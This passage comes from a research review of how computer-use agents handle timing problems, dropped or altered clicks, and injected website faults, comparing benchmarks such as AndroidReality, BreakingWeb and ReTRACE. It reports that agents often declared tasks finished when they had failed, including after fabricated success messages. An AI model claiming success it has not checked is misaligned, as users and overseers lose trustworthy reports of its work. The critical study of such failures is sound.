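Updating did better because it needs no second model call. Just before the click, software finds the balloon in the newest screenshot and replaces the old coordinates, which takes about a thousandth of a second. Chen and Wang's most convincing result comes from checking that speed was not the explanation. They held the model call, the moment of decision and the arrival of the click fixed, and changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. Between 4 and 16 pixels a second, the old screenshot gave no hits and the newest gave 100%.

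It is less clear how well the remedy would work outside their tasks. The software that updates the click is written for each task, with the target, such as a balloon or a four-digit code, specified in advance. Chen and Wang acknowledge this and say that a general model could do the job but would bring back the delay. On an arbitrary page, finding "the Continue button" again would mean solving the grounding problem a second time, within a few milliseconds. The results also depend on the model. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating the click raised success on a balloon drifting at 8 pixels a second from zero to 69%, compared with near-perfect results with Qwen.

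Correcting the coordinates is also the wrong response when the decision itself is out of date. When the trading signal flips from buy to sell, an agent that tracks the Buy button perfectly will still buy. The same could happen in an online shop if the total changed just before the agent confirmed a payment. The button would have the same position and label, so the harness could stop the click only if it had been set up to check the total.

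Chen and Wang then built the update method into a complete controller, Chronotope, and compared it with Agent S3. With the 27-billion-parameter model and 8 seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded every time and Agent S3 never did, mostly because Chronotope has the model write less. Agent S3 spent about 74% of its time on written checks, analysis and plans, much of which Chronotope leaves out, and Chronotope's median response was 85.5% faster. Those checks may help on tasks that are hard for reasons other than time, but none of the five tasks tested is hard in that way. Chen and Wang built these simple screens themselves to test their method, so the result is good evidence that the mechanism works but weak evidence of how much it would help an agent with everyday work such as filing expenses.

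### Events that fall between two screenshots

Updating a click helps only if the harness keeps capturing the screen while the model is processing, and most harnesses don't. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that the usual gap between screenshots is 3 to 5 seconds. A message that appears and vanishes within that gap never reaches the agent.

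*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicks Login and misses a cache error that appears and disappears before the next screenshot. The screenshot shows the login page as before, so the agent keeps clicking Login. To the agent, this looks exactly like a dropped click. An effect check on the next screenshot would correctly report that the login had failed, but not why. Waiting longer before taking the screenshot would not help, because the error would still be gone. The paper's own agent, which receives a recording of the screen, sees the error and clicks Refresh.

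Li and Shi tested a remedy on DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks with videos, phone calls, live dashboards and brief notifications. Their software monitors the screen between the agent's steps, saves pictures when something changes, transcribes speech, and has the model keep notes on what it saw. With this software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 82% of tasks, up from 38%, and GPT-5.4 completed 57%, up from 37%.

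Only part of that gain comes from catching what the agent would have missed. The software also gives the model a list of the controls on the page and a tidier record of earlier steps, and for Claude these alone accounted for 19 of the 44 points. The saved images added only one point until the model also wrote notes about them. On Gemini 3 Flash, removing the images raised the score from 45% to 57%. Li and Shi traced this to the number of images, which made the model's actions less accurate regardless of what the images showed. More frequent screenshots can therefore cause ordinary misclicks.

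Watching the screen also adds work to each step, which made agents react too late in browser games, the one group of tasks that got worse across the models. With Grok-4, the delay came from the model itself, which took 80 to 180 seconds per call. It completed 4% of tasks without the software and 25% with it, while a faster variant reached 47% with the same software. The variant is a different model, so speed may not explain the whole difference, but an agent that acts once every two minutes will miss most deadlines no matter how much it sees.

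### Deciding before the screen changes

If a model can't work out its response fast enough after an event, it can do some of the work beforehand. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* with a brief prompt to press one of three keys. While the screen is quiet, the model writes a short list of conditions, each with an action and a deadline, such as pressing a certain key if the prompt calls for it. When the prompt appears, the same model only has to pick the matching line. That took about 325 milliseconds, compared with 567 for an agent that works out its action from scratch.

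The saving matters only within a narrow band of deadlines. With 650 milliseconds to respond, the prepared agent succeeded in 33 of 42 trials and the ordinary one in 21. At 500 milliseconds, the counts were 28 and zero. Both agents failed when the prompt lasted only 250 milliseconds, and both succeeded when deadlines were generous. The researchers had first named 700 milliseconds as their main test, but the ordinary agent was nearly perfect at that deadline and the difference was not significant. They reported this result, then named 650 milliseconds in advance for a second round with fresh trials.

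Looking ahead did not help when the agent still had to write out its answer after the prompt appeared. An agent that predicted two steps, took one and then planned again never succeeded. This fits Chen and Wang's finding about restarts, because in both cases the agent has to wait for a full model response when it has the least time.

Dong and colleagues' agent pressed no wrong keys in the main experiment. They attribute this to the design, which discards any action that is past its deadline or matches no line on the list. An ordinary harness could similarly give each click an expiry time, after which it would take a new screenshot instead of clicking. This would not make a slow agent succeed, but it would turn some misclicks into harmless delays. The expiry time would be a guess, like the fixed pauses after a click.

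The method depends on being able to list the possible events in advance, which is easy with three keys. On tasks from DynaCU-Bench, where the events are more varied, the prepared agent did no better overall than the ordinary one. It did better on tasks where the model could list the right responses beforehand and worse on the others.

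## Fault-injection experiments: actions dropped or delayed on purpose

Fault-injection experiments interfere with the agent's actions, unlike the timing experiments, in which the harness delivered the clicks but the screen changed around them. Researchers deliberately drop, delay or alter actions, then compare the result with a normal run of the same task. Because they chose the fault, they know its cause, which is often unclear in bug reports and failed benchmark runs.

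### A layer between the agent and the phone

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, built their test on *AndroidWorld*, a set of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps that checks success by inspecting the state of the device. Their code sits between the agent and an emulated phone, and it can interfere in three ways:

- *State faults* change what the agent sees, for example with larger text, a dark theme or a rotated screen.
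- *Transition faults* put an unexpected screen in the way, such as an advert or a permission request.
- *Action faults* change whether, when or with what result the phone carries out the agent's action.

An earlier phone test, *D-GARA* (2025), also interrupted agents with permission dialogs and battery warnings, but Liu and colleagues list it in their benchmark comparison as not interfering with the actions themselves.

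Six of AndroidReality's 24 faults are action faults.

| Fault | What happens | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped action | The phone never receives the action | 8% chance |
| Delayed action | The action runs late | 15% chance, 1.5 seconds |
| Loading | A loading screen follows an action | Lasts a set number of steps |
| Frozen | The screen stops responding after an action | Lasts a set number of steps |
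| App hang | The app stops and needs a restart | Begins at step 2 |
| Reset to home | The phone returns to its home screen | Happens at a set step |

Dropping each action with a probability of 8% is a mild fault. In a ten-action task, all ten actions arrive about 43% of the time (0.92<sup>10</sup>), and in those runs the phone behaves exactly like a normal one.

The researchers tested eight open-weight agents with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each task one fault, the same for every agent, and ran it once. Agents could take up to 20 times as many steps as a person needs, so they had many chances to retry.

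### Which faults did the most harm

Six of the eight agents belong to the GUI-Owl family, and faults lowered their overall success by 13 to 25 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that action faults did the least harm to most agents. Their explanation is that an agent tends to repeat an action when the screen doesn't change, and the repeat usually gets through.

The published scores don't support that ranking. The table shows success without and with faults for two of the agents.

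| Type of fault | Tasks | GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 44 | 54.5% → 29.5% | 56.8% → 43.2% |
| Action | 28 | 42.9% → 30.4% | 50.0% → 30.4% |
| Transition | 44 | 31.8% → 29.5% | 61.4% → 35.2% |
| All | 116 | 43.1% → 29.7% | 56.9% → 37.1% |

(The task counts are inferred from the percentages. A split of 44, 28 and 44 reproduces both agents' overall scores.)

The 4-billion-parameter agent lost least to transition faults, and the 8-billion-parameter agent lost least to state faults. The two UI-TARS agents also lost less to state faults than to action faults. Action faults were therefore the least harmful type for at most four of the eight agents, so "most agents" can't be right.

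The opposite ranking would be just as hard to defend. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost 5.5 of the 28 action tasks (some tasks give half credit). At the rate it lost state tasks, it would have lost 3.8, a difference of less than two tasks, based on single runs. Each type of fault was also tested on a different group of tasks, and the 4-billion-parameter agent's scores without faults ranged from 32% to 55% across those groups. A fairer comparison would apply every type of fault to every task.

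The effects of individual faults also varied. Freezing the screen was one of only three faults that lowered success for all six GUI-Owl agents, whose average fell from 69% to 47% on what appear to be six tasks. Dropped actions reduced success only slightly for the 32-billion-parameter version of GUI-Owl-1.5, but more for the 8-billion-parameter version. This breakdown counted fault-injected runs that produced no result as failures, which could exaggerate the harm.

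The average run was slightly shorter with action faults, by 0.1 steps for the 4-billion-parameter agent and 0.5 for the 8-billion one. This doesn't support the explanation that agents coped with lost actions by repeating them, which should have made runs longer. It doesn't rule out retrying either, since a single repeat adds only one step and some runs may have ended early because the agent wrongly thought it had finished.

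### Baselines from another paper

UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the largest losses in the study, 35 to 39 points depending on the type of fault. These figures are unreliable because they don't compare the same tasks with and without faults. The model's three losses are all measured from a single overall score of 64.2%, and the three for the older UI-TARS-7B-SFT are all measured from 33.0%. According to a note to the table, baseline numbers come from the UI-TARS developers' own paper.

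A separate test suggests that 64.2% is far too high a baseline. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 120 that they added. Without any faults, it succeeded on only 29.7%, even though a task counted as a success if any of three attempts succeeded. In AndroidReality, it scored 25.0% to 29.5% *with* faults. The task sets and settings differ, but the faults may have lowered this agent's score very little. The 64.2% could come from a larger version of UI-TARS-1.5 or a different setup.

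### When repeating a click works

Liu and colleagues also reviewed the failed runs, including the screenshots, action logs and the agents' written reasoning. They found four common kinds of failure, two of which involve actions that had no effect or the wrong effect.

In one failure, called "stale-coordinate stuck", the agent keeps clicking a point that no longer fits the layout. For example, a change in display size moves a button, the agent clicks where the button would normally be, and nothing happens. It clicks the same point again, in extreme cases dozens of times, until it runs out of steps.

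The other is a silent action failure, in which the phone drops an action and the agent continues with its plan without noticing. These runs often end with the agent reporting success even though the screen never advanced.

Repeating a click can get a dropped action through but can't correct a wrong coordinate. If 8% of actions are dropped, independently of one another, a click and its repeat will both be dropped only 0.64% of the time, so one repeat nearly always solves the problem. The agents' resistance to dropped actions is partly accidental, though, because they repeat the click whether it was dropped or sent to the wrong place, without working out why it failed. *GUITester* (2026), a study of agents that look for bugs in apps, describes the same habit in GUI-Owl and another agent, MAI-UI. When a control didn't respond, they repeated the action until the run was cut off, because they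 couldn't tell a slow control from a broken one.

Whether an agent retries or carries on probably depends on what the dropped action would have changed. If a tap should have opened a new page, the agent can't take the next step in its plan until the page opens, so it has a strong reason to try again. If the tap should have ticked a box, the agent can still fill in the rest of the form and submit it with the box empty.

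Liu and colleagues don't count either failure, and the model may not have caused some of the stuck clicks. Two of the display faults also shrink the screen, to 94% and 88% of its original size. If the harness kept converting coordinates with the old size, the scaling error would make a perfectly aimed click at 1,880 pixels from the top of the 94% screen land at 2,000. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B fell from 56% to zero on the tasks with that screen, as one would expect if nearly every click missed. The test with two known points, described earlier, would show whether the harness caused the misses.

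In their example of a silent failure, the text on the screen was smaller, and GUI-Owl-7B tried to enter a phone number in the Phone field of a new contact but typed it into the Company field, then saved the contact. The phone had carried out every action it received, so this wasn't a dropped action either. An agent that doesn't check its results is vulnerable to both misclicks and lost input, and the recovery module that Liu and colleagues built checks for both.

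### Moving a click before it lands

AndroidReality drops and delays actions but doesn't change their coordinates, and it doesn't include the leading proprietary models. Gan and colleagues use AnTrap, which can intercept an agent's action and change its coordinates or its type, for example from a click to a long press. They tested 16 models, including leading proprietary ones. The table gives success rates for some of the models and for people.

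| | No fault | Click moved | Action type changed | Screen stops responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 69.9% | 67.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 68.6% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | not reported | 61.9% | 50.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | 64.8% | 65.7% | 63.1% | 55.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 17.8% | 21.2% | 23.7% |
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% |

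Across the 14 models with a result, moving a click lowered success by about 3 points on average, while an unresponsive screen lowered it by about 9. Three models did slightly better with moved clicks, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

This fits a narrower version of Liu and colleagues' claim. Agents cope fairly well when a single action goes wrong, but not when the screen stays unresponsive for several steps and repeating the action keeps failing. Gan and colleagues also trained a model in environments with these faults. It largely learned to handle faults in single actions, but improved little on loops and other faults that last several steps.

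AnTrap may make misplaced clicks easier to notice than they are in practice. It records the altered action in the agent's history, so the agent may be able to see that the click landed in the wrong place. After a real scaling error, the history would normally show the coordinates the model output. The three attempts per task can also hide a fault that ruins only one of them.

A moved click in AnTrap affects only one step, and the agent's next click can land normally. Neither AnTrap nor AndroidReality includes a fault that shifts every click by the same ratio, as a scaling error does, so the small loss from moved clicks is weak evidence about the errors that developers report most often.

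The number of steps an agent may take also matters. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, one using Claude Opus 4.8 and the others GPT-5.5, on 207 web and phone tasks with 42 kinds of interference. Interference reduced the number of tasks they completed by 14% to 79%, again counting any success in three attempts. These totals combine delays and misbehaving controls with visual clutter and misleading labels, so they don't isolate action faults. Each run was limited to ten steps, so an agent that needs eight steps for a task has only two left for retries. AndroidReality's limit is generous enough that an agent can retry with little risk of running out of steps.

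### Websites that confirm changes they haven't made

An agent that retries only when the screen fails to change will miss a failed action if the page shows a false confirmation. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests false confirmations among many other faults. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon. Each agent attempts every task twice, once on the normal site and once on a modified version. The researchers judge success by the data stored on the server, not by what the page shows or what the agent claims.

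They can modify the content they load into a site, the data on the server, the network traffic, and the page in the browser. A task can contain more than one change. Many of the changes add decoys, such as several nearly identical products, and have nothing to do with input, but the following ones concern actions or the page's response.

| Change | What happens | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated success | The server ignores a request, but the page receives a reply that looks like success | 210 |
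| Temporary error | A request fails, then works later | 60 |
| Latency | The reply arrives late | 34 |
| Altered input | The page changes what the agent enters | 3 |
| Covering layer | Something invisible or unexpected catches the click | 3 |
| Swallowed click | The page ignores the click | 2 |
| Stuck loader | The loading display never finishes | 1 |
| Double submission | One submission can take effect twice | 1 |

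BreakingWeb thus mainly tests how agents handle lost requests, and includes very few lost clicks. A swallowed click leaves the page unchanged, whereas after a fabricated success the page responds to the click and may even show a "Saved" message, although the server has stored nothing. The injected fault usually affects only the first few requests, so an agent can recover by reopening the relevant page, seeing that its change is missing and submitting it again.

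Six agents that read pages as text failed 70% of the 504 runs in which they received a false report that an action had succeeded. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false report and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order. It had completed the same task on the normal site.

Some of those failures had other causes, because many tasks combine a fabricated success with decoys. Yin and colleagues also compared tasks with only one of the two. Lost requests alone lowered the pass rate by 51.5 points and decoys alone by 4.8, but these were different tasks, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. A smaller test on three agents gives better evidence that lost requests cause failures. The researchers varied the number of lost requests from zero to three, and every agent's pass rate fell with each increase.

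Slow responses did less damage. The six text-based agents lost an average of 10 points on tasks that mainly require patience, compared with about 33 on tasks that mainly require checking a result. But repeated actions made up 25% of the classified failures on the patience tasks, the highest share for any type of task. Yin and colleagues suggest that the agents mistook a slow response for a failed one and tried again, which can submit a form twice.

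People coped better, with their pass rate on a subset of 140 tasks falling from 76.4% to 66.4% at the first attempt and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the task. However, the participants were research collaborators and may have been more suspicious of the websites than ordinary users.

### Loops and false claims of success

The six text-based agents in BreakingWeb receive a list of the page's elements and click them by name, so they can't make coordinate errors. Yin and colleagues also ran three of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, as GUI-only agents, which see only screenshots and click at coordinates. The GUI-only agents failed in very different ways from the text-based ones.

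| How failed runs on modified sites ended | Text-based agents | GUI-only agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent declared the task finished, but a required change was missing | 75% | 42% |
| Agent repeated the same action at least five times in a row | 7% | 56% |
| Agent made the required changes and also an unwanted one | 18% | under 1% |
| Agent stopped after a few steps | under 1% | 1% |

The table leaves out 432 of the 3,469 failed runs because they fitted none of these descriptions. It also undercounts looping, since a run that looped and then ended with a false claim of success counts only as a false claim.

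The GUI-only average hides a difference between models. Gemini and Claude never declared the task finished in 72% and 63% of their failures, respectively, and nearly all of these failures were loops. GPT-5.4 wrongly declared success in 66% of its failures. For all three models, most of the runs they declared finished had failed (65% to 94%, compared with 54% to 85% for the text-based agents).

The injected faults probably didn't cause most of the loops. The GUI-only agents also failed 66% to 90% of the tasks on the normal sites, so many of these runs would have failed anyway. Yin and colleagues think the agents often couldn't operate the interface and kept repeating an action that didn't work. The same models looped much less when they could click elements by name, so missed clicks are one likely cause. But the text-based agents also received clearer information about each page.

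A scaling error is another possibility for GPT-5.4. The harness sent it screenshots of 1600 by 900 pixels and treated the coordinates it returned as pixel positions in those images. Jahin and Parvez's first GPT-5 run went wrong with a similar setup because the model's coordinates referred to a smaller image. GPT-5.4 passed 61.3% of the normal tasks as a text-based agent but only 10.2% from screenshots, the widest gap of the three models.

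The modified sites still caused additional failures in agents that could often operate the page well enough to finish the normal task. On tasks that mainly test whether an agent checks its results, the pass rate of GUI-only Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 49.3% to 15.5%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 43.7% to 15.5%, a drop of about two thirds for each.

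## Recorded runs and recovery tests: what agents do after a failed action

When researchers don't deliberately cause an agent's mistake, they have to work out afterwards which step failed and why. Some review recordings of ordinary runs. Others start an agent partway through a run that has already gone wrong and test whether it can recover.

### Reviews of ordinary runs

Choi and colleagues had a language model read the records of GPT-5.4-mini's runs on OSWorld and label four kinds of failure, giving each run as many labels as the evidence supported. They then repeated the test with full screenshots from earlier, related runs added to the agent's input.

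| Type of failure | Ordinary runs | With added screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the goal, the plan or the next step | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Misread the screen | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Didn't find a command hidden in a menu or shortcut | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% |

These percentages probably cover all 316 tasks, not just the failed ones, because each works out to a whole number of tasks out of 316. The percentages for ordinary runs add up to about 250%, so runs had about 2.5 labels on average, and a grounding error in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure.

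On 50 web tasks from another benchmark, WebForge, grounding errors appeared in 70% of runs, while hidden commands caused trouble in 8%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the many small, closely packed targets on web pages. The difference in miss rate per click may be modest, because even a small increase affects many more runs. If each of a run's 30 clicks has an independent 1% chance of missing, about 26% of runs will contain a miss, compared with about 71% if the chance is 4%.

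The added screenshots helped the agent understand the task but made its aim worse, as extra images did for Li and Shi's agents.

When a click does nothing, an agent also has to judge whether it missed the target. *GUITester* tested agents on Android apps with 26 known defects. Some agents repeated a dead click until the run ended (see the previous section), and some found another route to the goal and never reported the defect. Others mistook a defect for their own error, as when GUI-Owl blamed a misaligned click after one app's "Clear Completed" button failed to remove completed tasks.

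An agent with a task to finish can sensibly work around a broken button, but if it assumes that it missed the button, it tends to keep clicking a control that can't respond. When seven existing agents were told to report defects and given tasks with an unresponsive control, the best, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, reported the defect in only 22% of attempts. GUI-Owl-32B did so in under 2%. In some of the attempts without a report, the agent probably never reached the faulty control.

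Users describe some of the same problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 people who had used such agents. The complaints included agents that couldn't locate page elements, couldn't cope with pages that changed, and handled their own errors badly. Users often watched the agent and corrected its mistakes themselves. The study can't show how common misclicks are, because the researchers searched for words such as "mistake" and "fault" and kept only posts about things going wrong.

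### Taking over after a real mistake

A recording shows only what one agent did after one mistake, so to compare agents, researchers need to give them all the same mistake. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* with GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark of 1,216 cases drawn from the failed OSWorld runs of 12 agents. Human reviewers found the step at which each run went wrong and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. Software replays the run up to the mistake, and in most cases a few steps beyond it. The agent under test then takes over, with the replayed steps as its history, and tries to finish the task.

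The reviewers sorted the mistakes into 11 types. For some of these types, the table shows how often agents still finished the task after the mistake, averaged over five agents.

| Mistake | Times labelled | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 21 | 45.4% |
| Clicked the wrong element | 64 | 43.1% |
| Action had no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Grounding failure | 105 | 35.2% |
| Skipped a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
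| Worked on the wrong file, cells or slide | 40 | 12.7% |

Agents recovered from input mistakes more often than from planning mistakes. The comparison is rough, because each type comes from different tasks, and the researchers don't report how often agents finish those tasks when nothing goes wrong. The types also overlap. The benchmark seems to contain 304 distinct mistakes, each tested from four starting points, but the reviewers gave them 518 labels. Typing errors usually came with a grounding error, in which the agent selected the wrong text.

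Agents recovered less often from a near miss than from a click on the wrong element, probably because the target they had missed was hard to hit. An agent that takes over after a failed attempt to drag a thin border still has to drag that border, whereas one that takes over after a click on the wrong menu may only need to close it. Clicking the wrong element also tends to change the screen, which makes the mistake easier to see.

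### How quickly a mistake becomes harder to fix

The replay can stop close to the mistake or continue for several steps as the original agent carries on with its plan. This table shows the share of tasks each agent finished. The last column shows how often the agent recognized, in its first written thought after taking over, that something had gone wrong.

| Agent | 0 steps later | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Recognized the mistake |
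|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

Qwen3-VL-Plus's score fell fastest soon after the mistake, by 4.6 points per step between the first and third steps and 1.7 per step between the third and fifth. Bu and colleagues suggest that scores fall because the computer's state drifts further from the goal and the mistaken steps in the history mislead the agent. The early drop is a reason against sending actions in groups, because if the first click in a group of four misses, the agent is already three steps past the mistake when it gets its next screenshot.

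The 0-step column is hard to interpret because the paper defines it inconsistently. One passage implies that the agent takes over just after the mistake, but according to another, it takes over before the mistake. If the second is correct, the drop between the first two columns includes the effect of the mistake itself. The averages by type of mistake would also include runs with no mistake, and so overstate how well agents recover.

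Qwen3-VL-Plus recognized the mistake almost twice as often as GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B, but this helped less than one might expect. The two started with equal scores, and after five steps Qwen was only 4.4 points ahead.

Better aim made a bigger difference. Adding Jedi-7B, a grounding model that finds the coordinates of targets GPT-5.1 names, left GPT-5.1's rate of recognizing mistakes almost unchanged but more than doubled the share of tasks it finished at every distance. This is mostly an improvement in general ability, though, because mistakes reduced success by about the same proportion with and without Jedi-7B. GPT-5.1's success rate at 5 steps was 48% of its rate at 0 steps on its own, and 52% with Jedi-7B.

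Bu and colleagues report that GUI-Owl-7B recognized 5.9% of mistakes but finished 15.6% of tasks one step after them. These figures suggest that an agent can recover without first recognizing its error, although they call recognition a prerequisite for recovery. The model may have noticed some mistakes later, since the recognition measure covers only its first thought. It may also have fixed some without noticing them, by repeating a click that had missed, much as agents did with the dropped actions in AndroidReality.

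These agents are well behind the strongest current ones. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 35% of OSWorld tasks in Bu and colleagues' ordinary test, while GPT-6 Astra completed about 90% of the 50 tasks in Aggarwal and colleagues' timing experiment. Newer models may therefore recover much more often, though both tests of GPT-5.1 suggest that a mistake does not necessarily reduce the success rate by a smaller proportion when that rate is higher to begin with.

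### Obvious mistakes and false alarms

Two examples from data that Bu and colleagues collected to train their own models show how an agent can correct faulty typing. In the image editor GIMP, an agent had to set a picture's hue to 5.5. It typed the number without first selecting the old value, which left "55155.9" in the field. The agent saw this and pressed Ctrl+A to select everything before typing again. In the other example, an agent typed terminal commands into a file manager's search box because the file manager was in front of the terminal. The search returned nothing, and the agent closed the file manager to reach the terminal.

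In both cases, the screen showed an obvious sign of trouble, and the correction took little effort. The errors would have been harder to notice if the hue field had already been empty or the search box had returned some files. A language model rewrote the agents' reasoning for the training data, so their explanations may be clearer than in the original runs.

Agents can also see an error where there isn't one. One of the models that Bu and colleagues trained was shopping for discounted shirts when a page failed to load completely. The model mistook it for the wrong page and clicked Back. From the next screenshot, it judged that it was still on the same page and clicked Back again, although it could have finished the task from the page it had left. An agent that is quicker to suspect mistakes may make this error more often on slow pages, where every action briefly appears to have failed.

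### Returning to an earlier state

GUI-RobustEval counts a recovery as successful if the agent finishes the task, by whatever route. Bang and colleagues set a stricter test, called ReTRACE, in which the agent has to put the computer back as it was before the mistake. It works as follows:

1. An agent completes a task. Software replays its actions three times, and the researchers keep the run only if all three replays succeed.
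2. Software replays the run up to a chosen step, which becomes the target state. A copy of the same model then deliberately takes the task off course, usually with one action or, in a longer version, five.
3. The agent under test gets a limited number of steps to recover.
4. Software replays the remaining actions of the original run. The recovery counts only if the task then succeeds and the recovered screen closely matched the target.

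The researchers first let the agents continue the task without telling them that anything was wrong. The table shows how often the agents had restored the target state on OSWorld by the time they ran out of steps.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

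Bang and colleagues conclude that current agents rarely try to recover. But the strongest agents did worse when they had more steps, which suggests that some recover and then carry on with the task. An agent that closes a stray window and continues passes through the target state, and after ten steps it may have nearly finished. ReTRACE still counts this as a failure because the original actions no longer fit the screen. The two-step figures are therefore a better guide to whether agents undo a mistake, although they also leave out agents that reach the goal by another route.

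The researchers then told agents to return to the target state and gave them a labelled screenshot of it. This raised the recovery rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points across OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B gained the most. The paper's summary calls the improvement more than tenfold, but that can't be true in every setting because Claude already recovered 27% of the time with two steps.

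In tests with several model settings, EvoCUA-32B, an agent trained extensively on computer tasks, restored the state after only 0% to 4% of short detours on OSWorld and 14% to 20% on WindowsAgentArena. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did so after 27% to 32% on OSWorld. EvoCUA completes about 55% of ordinary OSWorld tasks and UI-TARS only about 17%, so general ability doesn't explain why EvoCUA recovered less often. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model before and after such training.

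The instruction and the screenshot also revealed the mistake to the agent, so the higher rates measure only how well agents correct mistakes they don't have to find themselves.

### When the screen matches but the program has changed

Suppose an agent in a spreadsheet program opens a menu to click Recalculate but hits the item next to it, which turns automatic recalculation off. The menu closes, and the sheet looks the same as before. An agent comparing screenshots would conclude that the click had done nothing. When it later enters a new price, the total doesn't update, so the finished sheet shows the wrong total.

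ReTRACE's replay could catch this, because the keystrokes that once produced the right total would now leave the old total unchanged. But it catches only changes that affect the result the benchmark checks. If the misclick had turned off automatic backups instead, the replay would succeed, and the user might not find out until they needed a backup.

Bang and colleagues compared their test's verdicts with people's and found that neither a matching screen nor a successful replay is enough alone to establish recovery. In 50 cases where the recovered screen matched the target but the replayed task failed, people agreed 63% of the time that the recovery had failed. In another 50, where the replay succeeded but the screens differed, people judged the recovery a failure 82% of the time.

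The first result is weaker evidence about hidden changes than it appears. The instructions told people to rely mainly on how similar the screenshots looked, so they could easily have missed a changed setting. Some replays may also have failed for unrelated reasons, such as a pop-up.

ReTRACE also provides little evidence about small misclicks. The prompt for the model that derails the task includes the instruction "Do not make a minor mistake" and asks for a completely different screen. For short detours, the researchers then removed cases in which the screen after the wrong action looked too much like the target. This excludes clicks that land just beside a button and do nothing, and clicks that silently change a setting. Those errors could be easier to recover from because there is less to undo, but they would be harder for an agent to notice.

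### Recovery during a whole task

In a real task, nobody tells the agent that it has gone wrong or which state to restore. Bang and colleagues therefore tested recovery on full OSWorld tasks with two extra components, both based on Qwen3.6-Plus. One looked for errors after each step, and the other chose which earlier state to restore. The agent's own model then had up to ten steps to restore it before continuing.

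| Agent | Tasks completed without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, with standard deviations of up to 4.4 points, so all of these differences are uncertain. The researchers interpret the pattern as a sign that recovery helps agents that are good at it and harms the others. An agent that tries to go back and fails can end up further off course than if it had kept going.

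The clearest gain came from a separate test with Qwen3.5-9B, in which recovery raised success from 39.4% to 44.3% over three runs. The recovering agent saw the history only up to the target state, without the mistaken steps. The gain fits Bu and colleagues' suggestion that mistaken steps in the history mislead an agent. But this was the best of four versions tested, and the other three gained less than two percentage points each.

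Returning to the right state seems to help a lot when it works perfectly. For 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, the researchers reset the computer and replayed the run to a point before the error, then let the agent try again up to five times. It succeeded more often than when it started from the beginning, especially when it had few attempts. A harness usually can't do this in real work, because it can't reset a live website or unsend an email.

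When the agents restored the target state themselves, they often got it slightly wrong and didn't notice. One agent was changing a document's font, and the target state showed an open list of fonts. After the recovery, a terminal window covered the fonts, but the agent still tried to scroll through the list to find Times New Roman. In another run, the pointer was resting on a text-alignment button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text.

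The harness contributed to these mistakes. Before an agent resumed, the harness cut the later steps from the agent's history and reported that the environment had been recovered. The agent so had reason to expect the font list to be open, and only the new screenshot showed that it wasn't.

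## Trials of remedies: checking the screen after each action

An effect check would have shown the agent that the font list was closed. To make agents do such checks routinely, some researchers have trained the model to check its own actions, while others have left the model unchanged and added a reviewing step.

### The check, step by step

An effect check works as follows:

1. Before acting, the agent states the change that the action should cause, such as "a Save As dialog opens".
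2. It carries out the action.
3. It waits for the screen to settle and takes a screenshot.
4. It compares the screenshot with the previous one and with the stated change.
5. It continues with the task or responds to the failure.

The stated change has to be specific. "The page changes" would also be true after a misclick that opened the wrong menu. The right response depends on what the comparison shows:

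| What the comparison shows | Response |
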